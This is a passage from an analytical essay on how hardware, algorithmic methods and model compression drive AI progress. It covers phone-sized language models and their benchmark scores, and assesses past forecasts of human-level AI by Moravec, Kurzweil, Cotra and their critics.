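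Watson fits Sutton's account well. Its developers wrote dozens of programs to judge evidence, and language models that learned from text later did better without them. The chess program on the phone fits less well, because people had spent decades refining its knowledge of the game, and it needed far less computing than Deep Blue. Sutton could fairly reply that AlphaZero, which learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself on a great deal of hardware, eventually did better. But his claim is about what works eventually, and hand-built knowledge can work better for decades without refuting it. His essay therefore isn't much help for predicting the pace of AI from the price of chips.

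### Methods that pay off only at scale

Recent research suggests that the contributions of hardware and methods aren't separate, because some methods help much more when a developer has a lot of computing power. All the decompositions so far treat them as separate.

The evidence starts from a regularity in how language models learn. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points to a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, which found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as computing, data and model size grow, over six orders of magnitude. Apart from a part that no model can remove, the error follows a power law:

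error = A × C^(−a)

C is the training compute, and A and a are constants that depend on the method. Suppose that a new method has a larger exponent than an old one. Setting the two errors equal shows how much more computing the old method needs to keep up:

C_old ÷ C_new = k × C_new^d, where d = a_new ÷ a_old − 1

If the exponents are equal, d is zero and the new method saves the same fraction of computing at every scale. If the new exponent is larger, the advantage grows with the size of the training run.

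Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested which case is more common. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but when Gundlach's team removed the best-known improvements from a small language model, they found that most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two each. All the improvements together raised it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual gains.

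They then trained models of different sizes. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the network design that replaced it after 2017 and underlies today's language models, stood out because the transformer had a larger exponent. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, each tenfold increase in computing roughly doubles the transformer's advantage.

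The gains since 2012 come to a factor of about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year, when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical training budget for notable models in 2023. The switch to early transformers contributes a factor of 352. A 2022 finding about how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data contributes another factor of 3.7. Both changes matter more at large scale, and together they make up 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms.

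The result extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Training a model of that size in the usual way takes roughly 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than that 2023 budget. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result a lot, and researchers have put much less effort into scaling LSTMs than transformers. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data might account for some of that gap, since the experiments didn't test data. They also don't cover the reasoning models of the past two years.

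If the result holds, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older models are used for comparison. Transformers seem to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, even if nobody invents anything, because developers keep training larger ones. But the only gain over earlier transformers is a single twofold improvement from a design that uses just part of the network for each token. Much of the 39% of growth in effective compute that seemed to come from better methods would then also depend on rising budgets, so a slowdown in spending would slow both the growth in physical compute and the gains attributed to better methods.

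People with different budgets have seen very different rates of progress. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, which an iPhone 16 Pro could finish in a little over an hour at its theoretical peak, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain in about a decade, compared with the 32-fold gain Moore's law gives in ten years. At that scale, hardware may have improved faster than methods. The developers of the largest models, by contrast, got most of their efficiency gains from a design whose full value they could see only after paying for very large training runs.

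## How long leading AI takes to fit on a phone

New AI abilities usually appear in data centers first and reach phones later. Computers shrank because engineers made smaller switches, but AI is reaching phones mainly because developers make smaller models. According to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026*, the biggest breakthroughs came from new ways of building, training and compressing models, not from faster chips. Phone memory, which limits the size of the models a phone can run, has stopped growing for now. The iPhone 17 Pro has 12 gigabytes, and so does the iPhone 18 Pro, according to InternetUA's *iPhone 18 Pro вдвічі швидший за iPhone 17 Pro у локальному ШІ* (2026).

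### Quantization, distillation and mixture of experts

A phone has to keep a model's parameters in memory while the model runs. They take up:

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually release parameters as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 18 gigabytes, which is more memory than an iPhone has. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 4.5 gigabytes.

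Engineers call this reduction quantization. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small groups and picks 16 values that suit each group. If those values are 0.01 apart, the software rounds a parameter of 0.037 to 0.04. It must also store the spacing for each group, which is one reason Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5.

The phone also needs working memory, mostly to store intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. According to *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), a report by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, two 9-billion-parameter models each used 6.9 gigabytes in total on an iPhone 17 Pro.

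Some developers go well below 4 bits per parameter. PrismML's Bonsai 27B stores 27.8 billion parameters in about 4 gigabytes, or little more than 1 bit each. According to the company's own figures in *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, the average score on 15 benchmarks falls from 85.0 for the full-size version to 76.1. Math and coding scores barely fall, but the vision score drops from 72.6 to 59.6.

Distillation means training a small model on a larger model's outputs. Dubach explains in *On-Device AI Models Will Be The New Reason to Upgrade Your Phone* that the large model works through tasks with detailed reasoning, and the small one learns to imitate it. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of the same size, distilled from its own reasoning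 model, that scored 62%. Some of the gain probably comes from writing out long chains of reasoning, which takes time and drains the battery on a phone. Distillation also requires a better model to learn from, so it helps small models catch up with the frontier but doesn't advance the frontier itself.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This helps because a phone has to read the parameters it uses from memory every time it produces a token. The iPhone 18 Pro can read 115.2 gigabytes a second, so with 4.5 gigabytes of parameters, it can produce at most about 26 tokens a second:

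115.2 ÷ 4.5 = 25.6

If the model uses only 1 billion parameters per token, the phone has to read half a gigabyte for each one, and the limit rises to about 230 tokens per second. But all the experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones. Mixture of experts therefore reduces the time per token but not the memory needed, while quantization reduces both.

### How far small models trail the frontier

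In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes before anyone can run frontier-level AI on a single gaming chip. The best gaming chip at the time, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500 and had 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with about 40 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best scores of models small enough to run on such a chip and another to the best scores of any model, then measured the average distance between the lines in months.

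The lag was 6 to 12 months. It was about 7 months on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this, since its users ask their own questions.

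Newer estimates include larger models. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. One of these open-weight models, Kimi K2.5, has about a trillion parameters and would take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, also includes an October 2026 estimate of a 6-to-7-month lag in cyber capabilities, but no update of the gaming-chip figure.

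For phones, the best available evidence is a few individual comparisons:

| Ability | First frontier model | Model on a phone | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% on GPQA-Diamond | o1-mini, September 2024 | gpt-oss-20B, October 2025 | 13 months |
| 79% on GPQA-Diamond | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Qwen3.5 9B, by August 2026 | At most 18 months |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Gemma 4 E4B, April 2026 | 23 months |

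The first two rows combine Epoch AI's scores with reports of models running on phones. The phone in the first row was an Android model with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, according to *Video of GPT-OSS 20B running on a phone* (Willison, 2025). The third row comes from the investor Tunguz, who also estimated that the number of parameters needed to match GPT-4o's score had fallen 450-fold. That estimate is shaky because OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4o's size, and a single coding test is weak evidence of GPT-4o's other abilities.

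On these tests, models that fit on a phone seem to be one to two years behind the frontier, and those that fit on a gaming chip roughly half a year to a year behind. Epoch AI's warning about tuning applies even more to the phone figures, because they rely on only two benchmarks.

### The August 2026 phone tests

Artificial Analysis tested 41 quantized models and model variants that should fit in 8 gigabytes, including working memory. Of these, 33 ran successfully on an iPhone 17 Pro. The overall score averages five tests, which cover using software tools, following instructions, recalling facts, answering science questions and doing math.

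Each model could use up to 16,000 tokens per question, including the question itself. Artificial Analysis also calculated scores for a one-minute limit per answer, based on how many tokens the phone could produce in that time.

| Model | Time for a standard answer (seconds) | Score, 16,000-token limit | Score, one-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B (mixture of experts) | 5.7 | 58 | 47 |
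| LFM2.5-2.6B | 8.0 | 63 | 38 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 21.4 | 63 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | More than 25 | 61 | 14 |

The one-minute limit nearly reverses the models' ranking. Nanbeige4.2-3B produces 14 tokens a second on the phone, so it has to stop after about 850 tokens, usually before it has finished reasoning. The mixture-of-experts model's score drops the least because it is fast. Even these scores are slightly too high, since they leave out the time the phone needs to process the question.

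Long reasoning isn't always necessary. Google's Gemma 4 E4B scored within two points of Qwen3.5 9B but generated 5.2 million tokens across all the tests, compared with Qwen's 74.5 million. Faster phones will help too. The iPhone 18 Pro ran Bonsai 27B about twice as fast as its predecessor did, according to InternetUA, though limited power still restricts how long a phone can run at full speed.

Liquid AI, which makes the LFM models, measured the speeds. Artificial Analysis says it checked Liquid AI's method, and it measured the scores itself.

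The results differ most between science and recall. Without its long reasoning mode, Qwen3.5 9B got 79% on GPQA-Diamond, the highest score among the phone models. On a test of 6,000 factual questions, the best phone model, Ornith-1.0-9B, got 15% right. The two percentages aren't directly comparable. GPQA-Diamond offers four choices, so guessing gets 25%, while the factual questions offer none and many are obscure. Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* says small models aren't expected to know much about obscure subjects, so it weights avoiding wrong answers as heavily as giving right ones. LFM2.5-2.6B tied for first place by declining to answer.

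OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond in June 2023, barely better than guessing. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis ran the test differently, and Qwen's developers had years to prepare for the questions, which became public in late 2023. But Qwen's 48-point lead is probably too large for these factors to explain fully.

Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI hasn't confirmed. At 16 bits each, they would take up 3,600 gigabytes, 800 times as much as the 4.5 gigabytes of a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Using fewer bits per parameter (quantization) reduces the size by a factor of 4, and using fewer parameters reduces it by a factor of 200. At its long-run rate of growth, the memory on Nvidia's data-center GPUs would only have doubled over the same three years. So at least on this test, smaller models did far more than bigger memories to bring GPT-4's level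 of ability to a phone. Similarly, better methods account for more of the fall in the price of a given score than cheaper hardware does.

### Why reasoning shrinks better than recall

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much information a parameter can store by training models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because the facts were random, a model could reproduce them only by storing them, and the researchers could calculate how much information they contained. For example, there were 67,200 possible birth dates, so storing one takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The five facts together take about 47 bits.

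Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, so one invented person's facts take up about 23 parameters. With only 100 repetitions, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that other researchers have estimated a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also finds that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size, and that rare facts are hard to learn.

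At 2 bits per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model could hold 18 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so 15% on a factual test looks surprisingly low. There are several likely reasons for this:

- Quantization to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, which would leave 6.3 billion bits.
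- Most facts don't appear anywhere near 1,000 times in the training text.
- Useless text gets in the way. When there was seven times as much of it as useful text, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge, at 100 repetitions per fact.
- Real models also need parameters for language and reasoning.

Allen-Zhu and Li's results imply that a gigabyte of 8-bit parameters can hold about 2 billion bits of facts, since quantization to 8 bits didn't reduce capacity, but a gigabyte of 4-bit parameters can hold only 1.4 billion. For recall alone, a smaller model at 8 bits might therefore use a phone's memory better than a larger one at 4 bits. However, they tested only one quantization method, and newer ones may lose less capacity.

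Reasoning is different because one method can solve many problems. A model that has learned long multiplication doesn't need to store the product of every pair of numbers, and better training can teach it a more efficient method. But a model can't work out what year an obscure museum opened, however well it reasons.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested whether newer models improve at reasoning but not at recall. He gave 1,400 questions about facts, from famous to very obscure, to models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Earlier research had found that models' ability per parameter doubled every 3.5 months. If recall had improved at that rate, models of a given size would have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month. They gained 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA-Diamond, a reasoning benchmark, models of a given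 size gained about 2 points a month.

Some of the GPQA-Diamond gain may come from tuning to the benchmark or from writing longer answers, so it probably overstates how much reasoning has been compressed. The flat trend for facts is stronger evidence because it is based on 100 models, and SimpleQA, a factual test that Bojie Li didn't design, shows a similar trend, though for only ten models.

Mixture-of-experts models don't avoid the limit. Their total number of parameters predicted their factual scores better than the number they used per token, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge as models with 32 experts and the same total number of parameters.

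GPT-4 got 68.6% on Bojie Li's questions, while his trend line implies about 39% for a model with 9 billion parameters. By the same line, matching GPT-4 would take about 600 billion parameters, though the true number could easily be three times higher or lower. At 4 bits each, those parameters would take up over 300 gigabytes, more than 25 times the memory of an iPhone 18 Pro. If phone memory doubled every eight years, as memory per dollar has on Nvidia's data-center GPUs, phones would need almost 40 years to reach that size. Phone memory could well grow faster, but it would be a bad mistake to expect phones to match GPT-4 on facts as quickly as they passed it in science, which happened within about three years.

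### Watson against a phone

Watson had 16 terabytes of memory, about 1,300 times as much as an iPhone 18 Pro, though its advantage in arithmetic speed was far smaller. Watson also needed less memory than it had, since its data took up less than 1 terabyte.

Watson looked facts up in stored documents, while a language model can hold them in its parameters, which takes less space. The sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." takes up 37 bytes as plain text. The date carries about 16 bits of information. At 2 bits per parameter, 8 parameters could hold it, and they would take up 8 bytes if each were stored in 8 bits. But Watson could use a fact that appeared only once in its documents, whereas a model may need to be trained on it hundreds of times.

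Suppose first that the phone has no stored text. Qwen2.5-14B got 67% of *Jeopardy!* clues right, and Watson's best answer was right for 75.4% of the clues in its match. On Bojie Li's questions, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 points overall and about 28 points on questions of medium difficulty. If *Jeopardy!* clues behave similarly, a model would need between 28 and 47 billion parameters to gain the missing 8.4 points:

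14 billion × 10^(8.4 ÷ 28) ≈ 28 billion

14 billion × 10^(8.4 ÷ 16) ≈ 47 billion

At 4 bits per parameter, these models would take up 14 to 24 gigabytes, so the phone would need perhaps 20 to 30 gigabytes of memory, including working memory and room for the operating system. The estimate is rough because Watson and Qwen answered different clues. Bonsai 27B is almost large enough and already fits on an iPhone, but each of its 1-bit parameters can store at most one bit, so it probably recalls less than other models with as many parameters.

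The phone would need much less memory if it kept a text collection in flash storage. It could search an index for a few relevant passages and load only those into memory for a small model to read. English Wikipedia had about 4.5 billion words in 2024, by Allen-Zhu and Li's count, which is roughly 27 gigabytes of plain text at six bytes per word. That easily fits on an ordinary phone, and a phone with a terabyte of storage could hold a collection as large as Watson's. Bojie Li cites research in which this kind of search worked for less popular facts that models failed to recall.

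Speed wouldn't rule this out either. In Artificial Analysis's tests, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, read 1,024 tokens and wrote 256 in 2.9 seconds on an iPhone 17 Pro. Watson took about three seconds per clue, and a *Jeopardy!* answer is only a few tokens long, so the phone would have some time left for the search. Accuracy would be harder. Watson needed dozens of scoring programs to pick the right answer out of its search results, and a small model would have to do the same from only a few passages.

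## Forecasts of AI made from hardware trends, and how they fared

People who have used the price of computing to date the arrival of human-level AI have nearly all done the same sum as Moravec, with either a brain or an equivalent AI as the target:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(computing needed ÷ computing the budget buys now)

In 1999, Kurzweil used a figure of 20,000 trillion operations a second for the brain. Nvidia's H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and can do about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so $1,000 bought about 33 trillion. That is too little by a factor of 600, or 9.2 doublings. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every 1.7 years, the recent rate for AI chips, it would reach Kurzweil's figure about 16 years later, in 2039.

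If the brain needs a thousand times more than that, the wait grows by ten doublings, or 17 years, and the date moves to 2056. If it needs a thousand times less, $1,000 already bought enough in 2023. This calculation can therefore help to tell decades from centuries, but it can't identify the right decade. The date also depends on the doubling time. The original gap closes in 2032 with one doubling a year, and in 2046 with one every 2.5 years.

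These dates are all for hardware. To get a date for AI, a forecaster also has to assume something about when the software will be ready.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec needed a part of the brain whose job computers could already do, and chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. In his 1998 paper, Moravec estimated that it makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes:

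1 million × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. Scaling up gives 100 trillion instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

In 1988, Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons instead and arrived at 10 trillion, which *The Universal Robot* equates with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He switched to volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The 1998 paper lists 1,000 times as many neurons in the brain as in the retina, so scaling by its neuron counts would give only 1 trillion. Choosing volume over neurons can thus change the estimate by a factor of 100, or about 11 years at 1.7 years per doubling.

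Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and by adjusting it, one could make the test fit a wide range of brain estimates. Pocket Fritz 4 casts further doubt on the test, because it ran on a phone capable of very roughly 500 MIPS. If it played nearly as well as Deep Blue, the same reasoning would put the brain at about 15,000 MIPS, several thousand times lower than Moravec's estimate.

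His dates also depended on who would pay:

| Year of forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | Before 2030 |

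The first forecast came from the essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which suggested that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program might produce machines equivalent to humans "perhaps by the next decade". Nobody funded such an effort, so it is unknown whether it would have worked.

The 1988 forecast for supercomputers came true early. Moravec recounts that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations a second.

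Moravec's forecast that a $1,000 computer would reach 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions a second) by 2030 is harder to judge. By his figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990, so the forecast required computing power per dollar to double every 18 months. He thought it was already doubling every year and might speed up further. Growth slowed instead, but the forecast didn't require yearly doubling. At the recent rate of improvement, $1,000 worth of AI chips would reach 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second around 2026. But Moravec was thinking of general-purpose computers, and for ordinary processors 2030 now looks too early.

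Moravec predicted that a supercomputer powerful enough for human-level AI would exist by 2010, which people sometimes mistake for a prediction of human-level AI itself by that date. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040, about a decade after he expected the necessary hardware to become cheap. He also expected that by 2010, robots as big as people, with mental abilities like a lizard's, would be vacuuming, dusting and taking out the garbage. In 2010, households could buy small robot vacuum cleaners, but nothing like the robots he described.

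*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) similarly used estimates of the brain's computing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, a period that ends in about seven years.

### Kurzweil's predictions and their scores

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would match the brain's 20,000 trillion calculations a second. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion, and puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a luxury desktop provides less computing power per dollar than other hardware. Still, in 2023, $6,000 worth of H100 could do only about 200 trillion, a hundredth of the prediction. If computing power per dollar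 keeps growing at the recent rate, $6,000 will buy the predicted amount around 2034, 15 years late.

In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 10,000 trillion calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. In 2023, $1,000 bought about 1/300 of that computing power.

Both forecasts assumed that progress would keep accelerating. Kurzweil was writing soon after the fastest decade in Nordhaus's data, and no later period has matched it. Extending the average rate since the 1940s would have produced a more accurate forecast.

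Kurzweil predicted far more than hardware, and his overall score depends on who grades him. He rated 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as "entirely correct" and another 13 as essentially correct, a total of 94%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which used outside assessors, found the 2009 predictions about evenly divided between right and wrong.

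Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, divided them into 105 statements and recruited 46 volunteers to judge them, of whom 34 responded, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that more than half were judged strongly wrong. One was that people would hardly notice computers any more because they would be built into walls, clothing, jewelry and bodies. The exact share means little because the volunteers came through a single internet forum and many of the statements are vague, but accuracy below 50% is still far short of 94%.

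One reader who had also graded the earlier list had the impression that Kurzweil mostly overestimated changes in hardware and biology, and did much better on software. If that is right, it counts against treating hardware as the predictable part of the forecast.

Futurists often have poor records over 20 years. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu checked the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to evaluate, and found that all of them had done badly.

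Kurzweil's two most famous forecasts are for years still to come. He expects that by 2029 a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it has to convince judges that it is human. He predicts the "singularity" for 2045, when machine intelligence will exceed ours by so much that it transforms human life.

### Allen and Greaves on software

Even a correct hardware forecast doesn't explain how the software for human-level AI will be written. Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this objection to Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. They argued that human-level AI needs much smarter software as well as faster computers, and that people would need a scientific understanding of how the mind works before they could write it. They thought this understanding doesn't grow exponentially,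 because the deeper scientists look into the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to make the next advance. They called this effect the complexity brake, and it led them to think Kurzweil's date of 2045 was far too early.

Kurzweil replied within days that software improves exponentially too. His main example was a planning problem that computers could solve 43 million times faster after 15 years. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because the human genome, which contains the instructions for building it, compresses to about 50 million bytes.

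The planning problem is a favorable example, since optimization software has improved much faster than most software. The genome argument is better, but it shows less than Kurzweil wanted. Moravec had noted in 1998 that a few billion bits of genome can't specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, and inferred that the brain starts as regular structures that learning trims and shapes. A short set of instructions can still be hard to discover, and the learning may take an enormous amount of computing.

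Language models have since turned out to work roughly this way. The program that trains one is short compared with the model it produces, and nearly all of the cost is in the training. Developers built these models without the theory of the mind that Allen and Greaves thought they would need, and without copying the brain in detail, which was how Kurzweil expected to get the software. Allen and Greaves were right that cheaper hardware wouldn't be enough on its own, because better methods and larger budgets have each contributed more to recent progress than cheaper chips have.

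### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how much computing it takes to *run* something like a brain. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much it would take to *train* one, which is far more. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If people used such AI wherever it was profitable, the world economy would grow about ten times as fast as it does now.

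Cotra didn't know how much computing this would take, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors. One was the computing that all animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution. For the most important ones, she started with the size of a brain-like neural network and estimated how much training it would need. That depends on whether the network can learn from tasks that take seconds or needs tasks that take much longer. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

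She then forecast when developers could afford the training:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of methods

*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He concluded that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, and had more or less foreseen the enormous data centers of the following years. Her big mistake was expecting the efficiency of methods to grow about 30% a year, when newer estimates put it at about 200%. Alexander writes that she and Tom Davidson, who published a successor model in 2023, expected effective compute overall to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold.

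A simple calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Alexander puts the distance to human-level AI in Cotra's model at about 12 orders of magnitude. At a constant growth rate, the time to cover that distance is:

years = 12 × ln 10 ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

| Change to the forecast | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, starting in 2020 |
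|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Methods improve 68% a year | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Methods improve 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| All inputs as measured | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because her growth rates weren't constant. The 68% in the second row is the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers, which was her main source. She lowered it because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet aim at transformative AI. By this calculation, that adjustment added about four years to her forecast, and relying on image classifiers added another five. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019, and measured progress tends to be faster on hard tasks. Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Some of the 200% may come from larger budgets, if the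 biggest improvements in methods help only at large scale.

Another retrospective, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, applies newer data to Davidson's model, which originally forecast that AI would automate the whole economy around 2040. Faster growth in effective compute moves the forecast to late 2034. Also assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of the work in AI research moves it to late 2028, because this shrinks the training run needed for full automation by nearly four orders of magnitude. The average forecast is around 2030 after allowing for different scenarios and for slower growth in spending. According to the article, the 2.5% is hard to support with data, so about half of the revision depends on a rough guess.

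Cotra revised her own view before these retrospectives appeared. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised her 2020 estimate of a 15% chance by 2036 to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. In January 2026 she made new forecasts for the coming year, and within two months she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the ones for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

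Nobody can yet say that the original forecast was wrong, because 2050 is far off and transformative AI, as Cotra defined it, hasn't arrived. Some people who know her report well still think a median in the 2040s is reasonable for such a demanding definition. When Alexander calls her date 20 years too late, he is comparing it with other people's current forecasts. But one of the model's inputs has clearly failed. The model was also too confident, because it treated quantities such as the rate of progress in methods as single numbers instead of ranges. Alexander credits Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research, with pointing this out.

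### Do brains constrain the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, calling it "the trick that never works". A brain runs on about 20 watts, he argued, but nobody would predict human-level AI once computers can run on 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He thought they use computation just as differently, so the amount a brain uses is no better a guide to when human-level AI will arrive.

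In his view, the date depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much hardware AI requires given that knowledge. Only the amount of hardware people have is easy to graph. The hardware requirement falls as knowledge grows, and people can't learn how quickly by studying the brain. In 1988, for instance, Moravec could not have known that AI would come to depend on a separate training phase that uses far more computing than running the finished program.

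Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the anchors were useful for setting limits on when transformative AI would arrive. Once developers can afford to build it by brute force, somebody will probably do so or will already have found a cheaper way. The year when brute force becomes affordable is therefore a rough upper limit on the date.

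This argument works only if brute force would succeed, and Yudkowsky doubted that. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3, trained the same way, would stop improving at a level not far above GPT-3's. Later events favor Karnofsky because, as Alexander notes, more computing has mostly kept improving models predictably. But developers have also added new training methods, so nobody has tested exactly what Yudkowsky described.

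Yudkowsky also pointed out that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about 30 years away, whenever they are writing. Moravec's 1998 forecast, Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Cotra's of 2050 all fit this pattern. This is a good reason for suspicion, but Karnofsky fairly answered that if transformative AI arrives in the next decade or two, "a few decades" will have been a good forecast in both 1988 and 1998.

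The dispute resumed after Alexander's retrospective, which argued that the strange anchors had done little harm because the highest and lowest canceled out and the model's dates barely change without them. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* replies that averaging helps only when each estimate has some connection to the truth. If five inputs to a calculation are each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of about five. But if one input is meaningless, the answer is too. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, where more than 90% of the computing took place in nematodes (tiny worms) and surely has little to do with how hard it is to build AI.

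The economist David Roodman had raised a related concern while Cotra's report was still a draft. His main criticism, in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of the report's "ecumenical" treatment of different approaches. Extreme anchors affect the probabilities of early and late dates even if they leave the middle of a forecast unchanged, and Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many people now expect.

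Alexander and his critic also disagree about whether the new way of thinking that Yudkowsky expected has arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved models by letting them compute more while they answer. The critic counts this as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas training compute had grown about a hundredfold between earlier generations. Alexander thinks the change was too small to overturn a forecast that spans 12 orders of magnitude. A commenter on the critic's essay similarly argued that extra computing at answer time saved about two years but soon costs more than hiring people.

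Yudkowsky gave few dates of his own, so his record is hard to compare with Cotra's. He expected AI earlier than she did, and so far that looks right. His objection to basing forecasts on brains also seems sound. The evidence that more computing improves AI comes from experiments with AI models, and it supports extending trends in computing. But neither that evidence nor the size of a brain shows how much computing human-level AI will need.

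### A forecast below 1%

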